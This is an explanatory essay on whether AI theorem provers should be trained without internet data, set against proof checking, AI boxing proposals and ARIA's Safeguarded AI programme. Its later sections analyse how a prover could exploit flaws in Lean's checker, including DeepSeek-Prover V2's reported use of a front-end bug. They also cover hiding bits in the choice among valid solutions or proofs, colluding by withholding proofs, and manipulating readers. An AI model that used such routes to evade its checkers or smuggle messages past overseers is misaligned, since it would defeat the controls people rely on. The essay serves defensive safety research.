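# Training AI theorem provers without internet data as a safety measure

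## Provers, proof checkers and pretraining

A formal proof is mathematics written precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Engineers have long used such proofs to show that a chip or an operating system works as its designers intended, and since about 2020 neural networks have become good at finding them. Some AI safety researchers want to use AI to search for proofs that other AI systems are safe, so that people could rely on the proof without having to rely on the AI that found it. A few also propose training the AI that searches for proofs only on formal material, with no internet text, so that it learns little or nothing about human beings. How much this precaution could add depends on how much protection the proof already provides.

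### The parts of guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named the general approach and defined it by three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which a system will act, including how the system's outputs would affect it. The safety specification is a formal statement, in the world model's vocabulary, of what must not happen or how improbable it must be. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. When the paper was published, Dalrymple was at ARIA, a British research agency whose Safeguarded AI programme follows a similar pattern.

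One example is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to contain none of the security holes on a given list. The world model is modest and describes what inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can and cannot do.

The guarantee can be a matter of degree. Write M for the world model, S for the system and φ for the specification. The claim to establish then has the form

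P_M(S violates φ) ≤ δ

and an outright proof of safety is the case δ = 0. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing on the lower rungs. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can put a figure on how much of the space of possibilities it has left uncovered. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, formal proof included, counts as level 9.

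"Verifier" can refer to two very different systems. The prover is an AI system that searches for formal proofs, and the proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. The prover gives the checker a certificate, meaning a proof or other mathematical object that is far easier to check than to find. People still write the world model and the specification, perhaps with help from AI systems (world-modelling assistants). In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose much the same division of work, with humans keeping control of the specification and AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing from it.

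Finding a proof is far harder than checking one. As Tegmark and Omohundro point out, a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100. Checking any one of them takes a single pass. A checker for Metamath, one of the older formal systems, fits in 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that people need not understand the proof or the system it concerns, as long as they understand those few hundred lines.

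### A proof in five lines

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Avigad, de Moura and colleagues, in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, open their textbook with a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p". With the names changed, it looks like this:

```
theorem and_swapped (a b : Prop) : a ∧ b → b ∧ a :=
  fun h : a ∧ b =>
  have ha : a := And.left h
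  have hb : b := And.right h
  show b ∧ a from And.intro hb ha
```

The first line is the claim that, for any propositions a and b, if "a and b" holds (∧ means "and"), then "b and a" holds. Everything after := is the proof.

In the second line, we assume we have a proof of "a and b" and call it h. The word `fun`, short for "function", appears because in Lean a proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the premise into a proof of the conclusion.

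The third line takes the left half of `h`, which is a proof of `a`, and names it `ha`. The fourth does the same with the right half, which is a proof of `b`.

The fifth line puts the halves back together in the opposite order. `And.intro` takes two proofs and returns a proof of their conjunction, so applying it to `hb` and `ha` gives a proof of "b and a". The `show` at the front only specifies the statement that the line proves.

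Lean treats every proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the proposition as an item of that type. It checks a proof by working out the type of an expression and comparing it with the type in the claim, as Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains. Here h has type a ∧ b, so `ha` has type a, `hb` has type b, and `And.intro hb ha` has type b ∧ a. The whole expression turns proofs of a ∧ b into proofs of b ∧ a, which matches the first line, so Lean accepts it. If the proof ended in `And.intro ha hb` instead, the result would have type a ∧ b rather than b ∧ a, and Lean would reject it.

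The calculation does not depend on whether the five lines were written by a student, a generator of random symbols, or an AI trying to deceive its owners.

The same goes for proofs far too long for anyone to read. Lean users rarely write out each step. They call tactics, programs that search for the steps and can be arbitrarily complicated. The resulting proof must be an expression in a small core language, and a small program called the kernel checks it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, calls this design by its usual name, the "de Bruijn criterion", and notes that it means nobody needs to trust the tactics. Tegmark and Omohundro apply the point to AI, arguing that people can validate a safety proof "independent of the alignment status" of the system that produced it.

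The kernel itself must be correct. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a flaw, fixed that July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones. One defence is to run several checkers with different code. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker for Lean 4, which can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but is 20% to 50% slower than the original.

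### What acceptance leaves open

An accepted proof shows that the theorem holds if the axioms and definitions do. The Lean manual gives an extreme example. If a user declares a contradiction as an axiom, Lean will accept a proof that 1 = 0, and this is correct because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so users can detect such a trick.

A valid proof of a theorem that doesn't mean what its reader thinks is harder to catch than an invalid proof. The developers of Lean class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases, they recommend a tool that compares the proved theorem with a statement that a person wrote beforehand in a trusted file. No tool checks whether that statement matches what the person meant, and the developers list the absence of human error in the file among the assumptions that remain after every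 other check.

The statement in a safety proof is about the physical world, so there is more in it to get wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware underneath. The proofs could still have been correct, because they covered only the software.

A calculation from the same paper shows how this uncertainty compounds. Suppose a proof covers n steps into the future, and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Then one should believe that the system will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000, even with a flawless proof. Only a better world model can raise those figures, not a better proof checker or a more trustworthy prover. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every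 approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit.

### Pretraining, and three ways to withhold human material

Most modern provers are built from language models, which begin with pretraining. In this first and largest stage of training, a network learns to predict text and code gathered mostly from the internet. A frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, gets most of its breadth from this stage. It learns English, Python, some chemistry and a great deal of mathematics, and at the same time it learns in detail how people argue, what they want and what fools them. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro listed what language models could do, and they put theorem proving and writing code in the same sentence as planning attacks and deceiving and manipulating people.

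Models that specialise in mathematics are also pretrained on general text, with the mathematics added afterwards. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) describes how this was done for NuminaMath, which won a prize for AI mathematics in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 competition problems. Its makers started with a general or coding language model that other developers had pretrained further on mathematical web pages. They then tuned it on some 860,000 problems with worked solutions. Part of the reason for starting with general text is that there is little formal mathematics to train on. Mathlib, among the largest formal libraries, held 161,483 theorems when Yang and colleagues wrote, which is very little compared with the web.

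General pretraining can also make a model quite capable at formal proof. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, said in a talk that a general-purpose AI with no special training for theorem proving had converted the compression library zlib from C into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

Researchers have spent years reducing the human-written material used to train provers, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. Human proofs are scarce, and researchers want to know how much mathematics a machine can find unaided. Their papers use phrases like "from scratch" and "without human data" to mean at least three different things.

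Some provers learn without imitating human proofs, but they still rely on existing mathematics or on tools that people designed. In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019), the network learns from proofs that its own earlier versions found. It works inside HOL Light, a proof assistant with a large library of mathematics that people formalised. The prover in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) also learned from its own attempts. Its problems came from a large existing corpus, and it solved over 40% more of them than a baseline did within the same number of inferences. The subtitle of *TacticZero* (2021) includes "from scratch", meaning that the agent learns without examples of human proofs. The agent still works through the proof assistant HOL4, with tactics that people designed.

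A prover can also be trained without human-written theorems or exercises. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built an agent called Minimo that receives only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It makes up its own conjectures, aiming for ones that are hard but provable, and learns from its attempts to prove them.

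**No human text at all.** This condition concerns everything the network has ever learned from, including whatever happened before it saw its first theorem. A system could invent all its own conjectures, find all its own proofs, and still have started out as a language model pretrained on the internet. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) rules this out explicitly. Its agent starts from the primitive rules of a formal system, with no theorem library, no collection of proofs, no training problems from outside and no "natural-language priors". Human-written problems serve only to test it. (People did choose the rules, so a trace of human influence remains even here.)

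The third condition matters most for safety, and how strictly a paper limits the use of human proofs is a poor guide to whether its prover meets it. A prover trained to imitate thousands of human proofs in Lean, but no prose, would fail even the mildest condition, yet it would learn almost nothing about people beyond what it could infer from the names of lemmas. A pretrained language model that found all its proofs unaided would meet the mildest condition despite having learned a great deal about people. For this debate, a prover counts as trained from scratch if it learned only in a formal environment (axioms, rules, formal statements and a proof checker), with no pretraining on human text.

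Dalrymple and colleagues propose a looser restriction. Their agent would interact only with a formal theorem prover, and could only add to a library of formal facts. It would read only mathematics and computer science in natural language, so it would lack significant knowledge of the world beyond those subjects, which they think restricts its potential for seeking power. This agent meets none of the three conditions, because textbooks and papers are written by humans and contain human theorems and proofs, but the proposal shares the aim of building a prover that knows little about people.

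That aim seems slightly at odds with the argument from proof checking. Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of what data the prover was trained on. If the checker already makes it unnecessary to trust the prover, why also limit what the prover knows?

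## Who proposed withholding knowledge, and what ARIA planned

The idea of keeping an AI ignorant of people is older than guaranteed-safe AI. Most of its early advocates were thinking of systems far more general than a prover. No proof checker could vet those systems' answers, so safety depended more on keeping them ignorant. Some advocates wanted to withhold every fact about our world, while others wanted to withhold only an understanding of minds.

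### Simulated worlds and one-bit answers

The philosopher David Chalmers described an early version of this proposal in a 2009 talk on the intelligence explosion, also called the singularity. In *The Singularity* (2010), he traces the basic argument for such an explosion to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could therefore design better machines, and those could design better ones again.

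Chalmers wanted to make such an explosion "leakproof". According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of the talk, developers would go slowly and create the AI inside a simulated world, with no input from outside and no "red pills". (In the film *The Matrix*, the red pill shows the hero that his world is a simulation.) People could watch the simulation, but the intelligences inside must not be able to tell how the watchers reacted. A superintelligence that could see its effect on people might learn to manipulate them into letting it out.

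The developers concentrate on stopping information from getting in through the barrier, since some has to come out for anyone to benefit. The ban on red pills is meant to prevent what AI researchers now call situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is an AI and of how people train, test and use it.

Chalmers's rules hide our world from the AI, but it could still learn about minds. The inhabitants of a simulation might be able to study one another and become shrewd about their own psychology. How much that would help them understand humans presumably depends on how much they resemble us.

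Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), focused on the AI's output. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a page on Arbital, the website where he published much of his thinking about AI, he imagines a conversation between Alice and Bob. Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions would be safe, and Bob keeps finding flaws in her design. The second half is still in note form, but the argument is clear enough.

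Alice first seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to send back answers. Bob suggests the AI might produce other radio signals by controlling the currents in its own transistors. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob replies that the AI can still manipulate the human who reads the answers.

"We won't tell it about humans," says Alice. Bob thinks the AI may deduce an awful lot from its own code.

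So Alice limits each answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives, because an AI could also send information by varying the delay. She would like to ask which of two policies is better for getting the world through the dangers of AI. Bob objects that she can't trust the reply, and that even an answer this short could steer the future towards a hostile AI.

Alice gives up on advice. In her final design, the AI produces proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms for most of mathematics. A verifier checks each proof and outputs a 0 or a 1, and then thermite destroys the proof without anyone having read it. Bob agrees that this might work.

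By this stage, the argument no longer depends much on the AI's ignorance of humans, because a sound verifier, like Lean's kernel, accepts only valid proofs, wherever they come from. All a deceptive AI can still do is hold back a proof it could have found, so people can infer very little from a 0.

Bob still objects that the box is useless. Alice proposes asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He says researchers at MIRI spend most of their time thinking up theorems and rarely know exactly which one they want proved. In his view, Alice's box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's only perhaps a week or a month ahead. Alice offers to let the AI suggest theorems too. This would again let the AI send people a wide range of information, and Bob worries that it would hide something deadly in a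 proposed design for future AI.

A commenter on the page compares the box to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Even if the box only answers yes or no, people can get the values by asking whether there is a solution that starts with 1, then asking about the next digit, and so on. A formula with 1,000 variables takes about 1,000 questions. One-bit answers therefore slow the flow of information, but they don't limit the total unless someone also limits the number of questions.

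Guaranteed-safe AI partly answers Bob by giving the AI in the box a theorem that people badly want proved, which is that a particular system meets its safety specification. But somebody still has to design that system. If the AI in the box designs it, people must take a large and complicated object out of the box, which raises Bob's worry again.

### Ignorant of minds but not of matter

Yudkowsky also considered a much less restricted AI. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one that carries out limited tasks in the physical world. It may learn without limit about materials and technology, but it can represent minds only through a class of models its makers have approved. The name refers to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's school, who avoided talking about people's inner mental lives.

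Besides manipulation of the programmers, Yudkowsky hopes to reduce three other dangers this way. One is "mindcrime", in which an AI models a person in such detail that the model is itself sentient and can suffer. Another is that an AI that understood minds well could improve its own, and the third is that an AI might start modelling hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. A prover that knew only formal mathematics would presumably avoid most of these dangers too, but it couldn't build anything. The genie interests him because its restriction is one of the few that might make an AI safer to build while leaving it able to change the world's prospects.

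The restriction would be hard to enforce. A genie working in the physical world encounters humans and their effects everywhere. Its makers would need a reliable way to tell whenever it was modelling a human or, Yudkowsky adds, anything humans have partly affected, which includes most of what one would want a genie to work on. If the AI can modify itself, the restriction must also survive the modifications. The alternative is an AI that cannot improve itself and runs on algorithms its makers understand, with human monitors approving each new subject. Even then, he notes, the monitors would struggle if the AI tried to start a new line of thought about humans every second.

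Yudkowsky grants that preventing an AI from thinking about minds severely limits its usefulness, since it then can't help people work out what they value or how to build safer AI. In a comment on the Arbital page, alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he would find it "shocking" if people accepted such a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier, because he found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI until it began to think about people. He thought such a system would have something deeply wrong with it that would cause trouble one way or another.

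In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a more general case. They started from the problem that nobody can write down human values. Much safety research therefore has an AI learn them indirectly, from what people say, do and approve of. Such an AI needs a model of human beings. Kumar and Garrabrant urged caution about these designs and more work on designs that do without human models. They were arguing for a research direction, so they did not specify a training set or an output channel.

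The main safety argument for this approach is that an AI that has learned little about people would have to learn much more before it could manipulate them. It is less likely, for instance, to trick anyone into launching nuclear weapons. The main argument against it is that avoiding human models also rules out human supervision of how the AI thinks. If people judge its thinking and it learns to satisfy them, it will learn about them in the process. For a general AI, this means a hard choice between two kinds of protection. The choice is easier for a theorem prover because a program can do the judging.

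Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, made the general idea more concrete with a proposal he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what happens inside a network, to make sure that the model wasn't reasoning about anything else. Hubinger refers to Kumar and Garrabrant for the rationale, which is that a model without detailed knowledge of human behaviour should be far less able to trick people.

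STEM AI does general scientific work. It might work out how a protein folds or develop nanotechnology, and no proof checker verifies its answers before a laboratory uses them.

Hubinger himself thinks STEM AI is likely not "outer aligned". A training objective is outer aligned if people would like a system that really did try to optimise it. Nothing in the objective "solve science problems" protects people, and resources and freedom from interference are useful for solving almost any problem. The best possible problem-solver would therefore have goals that put it in conflict with people, however little it knew about them at the start.

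Hubinger thinks STEM AI could still be safe in practice, because training might never produce a system that pursues its objective so single-mindedly. He thinks the absence of human models could make this significantly easier to ensure, since a model that has to represent agents, such as humans, is more likely to become an agent itself. This reason is separate from concerns about manipulation.

He also points out that a model that considers only scientific problems could still create other models that consider things outside the sandbox. He says developers could either try to prevent the model from optimising internally towards goals at all, or make sure that any such optimisation is "myopic", meaning that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard rather than by the output's later consequences.

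Hubinger objects that STEM AI cannot help with alignment, an objection he raises to none of the other ten proposals. Its safety comes from not thinking about humans, but aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. STEM AI could be worse than useless if the technology it produced made powerful AI easier to build but no easier to align. Developers might use it on problems that could help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but he is unsure that this would work. He also doubts that such a restricted system would satisfy the people who want advanced AI.

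Withholding knowledge suits a theorem prover better than a general AI scientist, because a prover can contribute to safety without understanding alignment, as long as somebody else has written the theorem. Whoever writes the world model and the specification still needs knowledge about people.

### What davidad proposed

Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", had worked out a plan of this kind called Open Agency Architecture. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explains it at length. Dalrymple proofread their text and wrote much of its annex, so it is good evidence of what he wanted his AI systems to learn from.

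The plan uses AI systems close to human level to build a detailed formal model of the world. Developers then train another AI inside the model and verify that it avoids catastrophes and respects a rough list of human preferences. The plan uses language models at almost every stage. The "modelers" draw on all human knowledge to write the world model, which people then check line by line. Dalrymple imagines a review of some two million scientific papers. The "elicitors" help people express their wishes formally, and some elicitors look for extreme situations in which every stated wish comes true and people are still unhappy. Pretrained language models called "generators" supply the first rough ideas for a strategy. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, then refines those ideas.

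Model checking serves as the prover. It is an automated method for establishing whether a strategy can break the specification anywhere in the world model. The number of cases is enormous, so the checker needs heuristics for choosing which to examine first. According to Kolly and Segerie, language models also supply these heuristics, perhaps through prompts in ordinary English.

The annex contains a plan for building such a heuristic:

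1. Take an existing solver that relies on hand-written heuristics, such as PRISM or Z3, and add code that records its intermediate states.
2. Run it on a wide variety of problems and collect the records.
3. Fine-tune a language model on them.
4. Put the language model in the place of the hand-written heuristic.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on solving the problem and shrinks as the solution takes longer.

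The fifth step is much like training a prover from scratch, since the reward comes from a formal tool, not from human judges. But the model starts this step with everything it learned as a language model.

The way at least one supporter has described the plan may explain how the stricter idea became attached to davidad's name. The supporter called its proof-searching AIs harmless once boxed (isolated so that they can affect the world only through a narrow, inspected output), because they would only be trained to play the game of searching for formal proofs. This describes the task but doesn't specify what the network had learned beforehand. The natural reading is a prover that has never seen anything else, but a pretrained model fine-tuned only on proof search would also fit, and would be closer to the annex.

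Dalrymple co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes the looser restriction on knowledge. But neither that proposal nor the plan that Kolly and Segerie explain calls for training a prover from scratch.

### What ARIA asked for

At ARIA, Dalrymple had public money to spend on the idea, and the agency's documents are more specific about the AI involved. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the programme's thesis. Version 1.1 takes account of feedback on the first version, published in February 2024. The aim is to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Early applications might include balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials more efficiently.

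The gatekeeper has three AI components, all of which Dalrymple describes as "building on pre-trained frontier models". The first writes the world model and the specifications. The second searches for proofs that a system stays within probabilistic bounds and passes its certificates to a formally verified proof checker. The third turns a powerful frontier model into a neural network that is easier to verify.

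The prover in this design therefore starts with the same broad pretraining as a chatbot. It depends on this pretraining because Dalrymple wants the model to drive the proof search through in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from material in the prompt. Language models acquire much of that ability in pretraining. Under Technical Area 2, the machine-learning part of the programme, researchers would copy one frontier model and fine-tune the copies in different ways. The prover and the world-modelling assistant would both be copies of this model, so the prover would have learned everything about people that the assistant had learned before fine-tuning.

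Dalrymple is comfortable with this because certificates are supposed to let him rely on "black-box advanced AI systems" for the hard work of finding proofs without losing confidence that the proofs are correct. His argument relies only on proof checking, not on keeping the AI ignorant.

He isn't sure that full proofs will be feasible, so the thesis also allows a weaker kind of certificate. An algorithm estimates a probability by random sampling and keeps a record of its run. Researchers prove beforehand that the algorithm's estimate approaches the right answer given enough computation, or that the estimate is probably close. The checker confirms that the record is valid and that the random numbers match those from a verifiable public source. Without this second check, an AI could keep trying random numbers until it found some that made a dangerous system look safe.

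Version 1.1 widens the scope further by admitting estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided that they incorporate adversarial training. This takes the programme down to level 7 on the verification scale from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one step below the point where strong guarantees begin. At that level an AI searches for the worst case that the world model permits, so its trustworthiness matters a good deal. If it found a disaster and did not report it, the estimate would be too low, and no proof checker would catch the error. The case for using an AI with little knowledge or few motives of its own is therefore stronger here than it is for outright proof, although Dalrymple does not make this argument.

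In April 2025 ARIA invited teams to plan this work. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), includes a diagram with two kinds of AI. Assistants at or below human level help experts write world models and specifications. The other kind is a "highly-advanced AI system" that would be unsafe to deploy directly but can, if kept "securely boxed", produce solutions to particular tasks and proof certificates for those solutions.

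This box has a much wider opening than Alice's. A solution might be a control program for a power grid, with plenty of room to hide things. The certificates in ARIA's diagram are to show that the solution is correct and also that it is unique, and a likely reason for the second requirement is to leave the AI nothing to choose. Suppose that k different solutions satisfy the specification. By picking one of them, the AI can send out

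log₂ k bits

of information that nobody asked for. A million acceptable solutions allow about 20 bits, and a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers could allow vastly more. When only one solution qualifies, k = 1 and the hidden message has zero bits. Uniqueness looks very hard to achieve for a neural network, because a tiny change to one of its numbers will often give another network that is just as safe. The specification would need a rule that singles out one of them.

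Boxing restricts what the AI can send out, but not what it knows. The April call repeats that the work would build primarily on "mainstream pre-trained frontier AI", so the boxed AI could know as much about human psychology as any other frontier model.

In June, ARIA published a second call under the same title, *Safeguarded AI* (2025). It offered £18 million of the programme's £59 million to a single non-profit organisation for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA later cancelled this part of the programme. ARIA now described its aim as a "secure production facility" that would contain frontier AI and produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees.

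Applicants needed world-class cybersecurity and serious measures against leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) or algorithmic ideas. Much of this security was meant to prevent theft rather than to contain the AI. ARIA had explained in its April call that success would create substantial risks of misuse, because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for harmful ones.

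ARIA planned to rely on checking, isolation and security, and did not call for withholding knowledge about people from the prover. Its programme is evidence that credible funders took AI-generated safety proofs seriously, but not that they supported withholding such knowledge.

The table runs roughly from the most knowledge withheld to the least, and begins with a prover trained from scratch for comparison.

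| Proposal | Kind of system | What it may learn | What it may send out | Main danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover trained from scratch | Prover | Axioms, rules, formal statements and the checker's verdicts | Formal proofs | Manipulation of people |
| Chalmers's leakproof singularity | General intelligence | Its simulated world, with no input from ours | Whatever the watchers can observe | Persuading people to release it |
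| Arbital's provability oracle | Prover | Nothing about humans or its hardware; training otherwise open | One bit per theorem, from the verifier | Manipulation and hidden messages |
| The agent in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Prover | Mathematics and computer science, including human texts | Additions to a library of formal facts | Power-seeking |
| Hubinger's STEM AI | General scientist | Abstract science, engineering and mathematics | Solutions to technical problems | Deception of people |
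| Arbital's behaviourist genie | General agent | The physical world, with minds only through approved models | Actions in the world | Manipulation, mindcrime and self-improvement |
| ARIA's boxed AI | Prover and designer | No restriction; starts from a pretrained frontier model | Solutions with proof certificates | Harm from deploying an unsafe AI directly |
| Dalrymple's world-modelling AI | Modelling assistant | No restriction; starts from a pretrained frontier model | Draft models and specifications for experts to audit | Errors in the world model or specification |

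## What ignorance of people adds to a proof checker

A proof checker establishes only that a proof follows the rules. A good checker would reject a false proof from a prover sealed in a box, but the prover could also cause harm in ways that have little to do with the rules of proof. The table lists the main dangers and what ignorance of people would add to the checker in each case.

| Possible harm | Does the checker stop it? | Does ignorance of people help? |
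|---|---|---|
| The prover submits a false proof | Yes, if the checker has no flaws | It makes no difference |
| The prover takes advantage of a flaw in the checker | No | Very little |
| The prover picks a harmful solution from several valid ones | Only if it also requires a proof that no other solution exists | Yes, if the prover can't tell which solutions would hurt people |
| The prover influences people who read its output | No | Yes, a great deal |
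| The specification is wrong | No | No, and it may make matters worse |
| Someone steals or misuses the prover | No | Somewhat, because the prover has fewer harmful uses |

### Flaws in the checker

Trusting an accepted proof, whoever found it, assumes that the checker is sound. Nora Ammann, ARIA's programme director for Safeguarded AI, states this condition in version 2.0 of the programme thesis (2026), where she plans a database in which every theorem is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms".

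People found several flaws in Lean in 2026, some with the help of AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find the kernel flaw that Lean's developers fixed in July. A malicious program could exploit the flaw only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to pass off a bad proof. The flaw did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may have been written to deceive.

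Another kernel flaw did get past comparator. The Lean Language Reference notes that nanoda, an independent checker, did not share this flaw. But nanoda had an unrelated flaw, since fixed, and a single proof could exploit both.

Extra checkers still help. If each has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that a prover could exploit, the chance that three checkers are all flawed is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The real chance is probably higher, because programmers learn from one another's designs. Extra checkers protect much better against honest mistakes than against a prover searching for flaws, because a mistaken proof would have to hit a flaw in every checker by accident, while the prover could target all of them at once.

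Flaws outside the kernel also matter. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean. While using GPT-5.6 in a code review experiment, the security company found that two parts of Lean could give different results for the same calculation. This produces a contradiction, which the company used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who used Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one, which lets proofs rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem in about three hours and the rest within five days.

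In these cases, people were examining Lean's code or helping an AI to do so. A prover can also come across a flaw during training, without anyone looking for one. DeepSeek-Prover V2 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. Rute (2025) explained on a Lean forum, in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, that at least three of its proofs relied on a flaw in an old version of Lean's front end, which processes a proof before the kernel sees it. Lean reported no error, even though the kernel never checked the proofs. Rute didn't know whether anyone had noticed the flaw before the model did.

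The effect on DeepSeek's results was probably small. Rute expected its score on one well-known benchmark to change by less than a percentage point. He added that listing the axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist.

A prover can learn to exploit a flaw in the checker without any intent to deceive. Suppose it makes a million attempts at hard theorems. In 999,000 of them it attempts a valid proof and succeeds once in a thousand, which earns about 1,000 rewards. In the other 1,000 it happens to use a flaw that works every time, which earns another 1,000. The flaw accounts for only 0.1% of the attempts but half of the rewards, so training will push the prover to use it more.

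Ignorance of people would not prevent a prover from exploiting flaws in its checker. The trick DeepSeek-Prover V2 learned involved nothing about human beings, although that model was pretrained, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about a prover trained from scratch. A prover trained from scratch might be trained only to satisfy one checker, and it would learn more about that checker than about anything else. Ignorance of software might help a little, because such a prover would have to find flaws by trial and error, while a pretrained model's training data may include Lean's source code and discussions of its bugs.

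Better checking is a more direct defence. *SafeVerify*, a tool for Lean, rechecks a submitted proof with the kernel, compares its theorems with the intended ones, and allows only the three standard axioms. Its documentation lists some things it does not catch. Rute (2025) wrote in December that AI exploitation of Lean's quirks had been rare so far but could become more common.

Developers could also train the prover against one checker and keep a different one for the final decision. The prover would then get no practice against the final checker. This protection could weaken if developers retrain the prover whenever it fails the final check, because they will gradually select for provers that pass it, honestly or not. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the same effect when people audit an AI's work. They consider it less worrying than training against the auditor directly, partly because the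 selection happens less often.

### Choosing among valid answers

A prover can do harm without submitting anything false because, as with ARIA's boxed AI, its choice among N acceptable answers can carry log₂ N bits of information. That is 10 bits if there are 1,024 acceptable answers and none if there is only one.

Ten bits can encode only two letters of the alphabet, too few for a persuasive message, but they can select one of 1,024 control programs for a power grid. Suppose exactly one of those programs would cause a disaster that the specification fails to rule out. A prover that chose without regard to the consequences would pick that program about 0.1% of the time, while a hostile prover that could recognise the disaster would pick it every time.

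A prover with no information about people is more like the first of these, because it cannot identify which program would hurt them. It might be able to do so using the world model, if that includes facts about people. Ignorance also helps little when most valid solutions are dangerous. Paul Christiano considers this possibility in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). If almost all cures for cancer also wiped out humanity, people would be in danger even if the AI had no influence over which one they received.

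Christiano imagines a brilliant and hostile genie in a bottle that can send messages only through a filter. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could still contain a coded threat, so the filter gives only a yes or no at a fixed time, much like Alice's box. People first ask a series of genies about the length of the shortest proof, then recover its digits one question at a time, as with the SAT solver. If the genies always find a proof when they can, people get the shortest one, or the first in dictionary order if several are equally short, and the genies cannot influence which proof that is.

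This would take about two questions per bit. Christiano also sketches a faster method, which adds random constraints until only one proof satisfies them all, so the filter can safely release that proof in full. He estimates this would take about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. ARIA's demand for uniqueness relies on the same principle.

The weak point is that a genie can pretend not to find a proof. Christiano proposed destroying the genies that failed and freeing the ones that succeeded, to give each a strong reason to be honest. Commenters replied that the genies might cooperate without communicating, if each held back every proof except those containing a message that would help them all. Christiano added a note conceding that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

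A certificate of uniqueness avoids this problem by proving that no other solution exists, so people don't have to treat the prover's failure to find one as evidence. But the prover can still choose between answering and giving no answer, which conveys one bit even when there is only one solution.

The certificate is a larger gap, because a theorem with a unique solution can have many proofs. If a proof contains ten pairs of steps that could go in either order, it has 1,024 valid versions, and the choice among them can carry another 10 bits. A long proof could carry far more. So only the checker should see the certificate, and destroying it afterwards, as Alice does with thermite in the Arbital article, is a sensible precaution.

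A hundred answers with 10 bits each could together carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text. To use those bits, the prover would need both a way to coordinate its answers and knowledge of what to write.

### Persuading people who read the output

To manipulate people deliberately, a system has to predict how they will react. A prover trained from scratch has no English in its training data and no evidence that anyone reads its proofs. Even if it gained a large hidden channel to the outside, it would lack the information to predict what would frighten or tempt the person at the other end.

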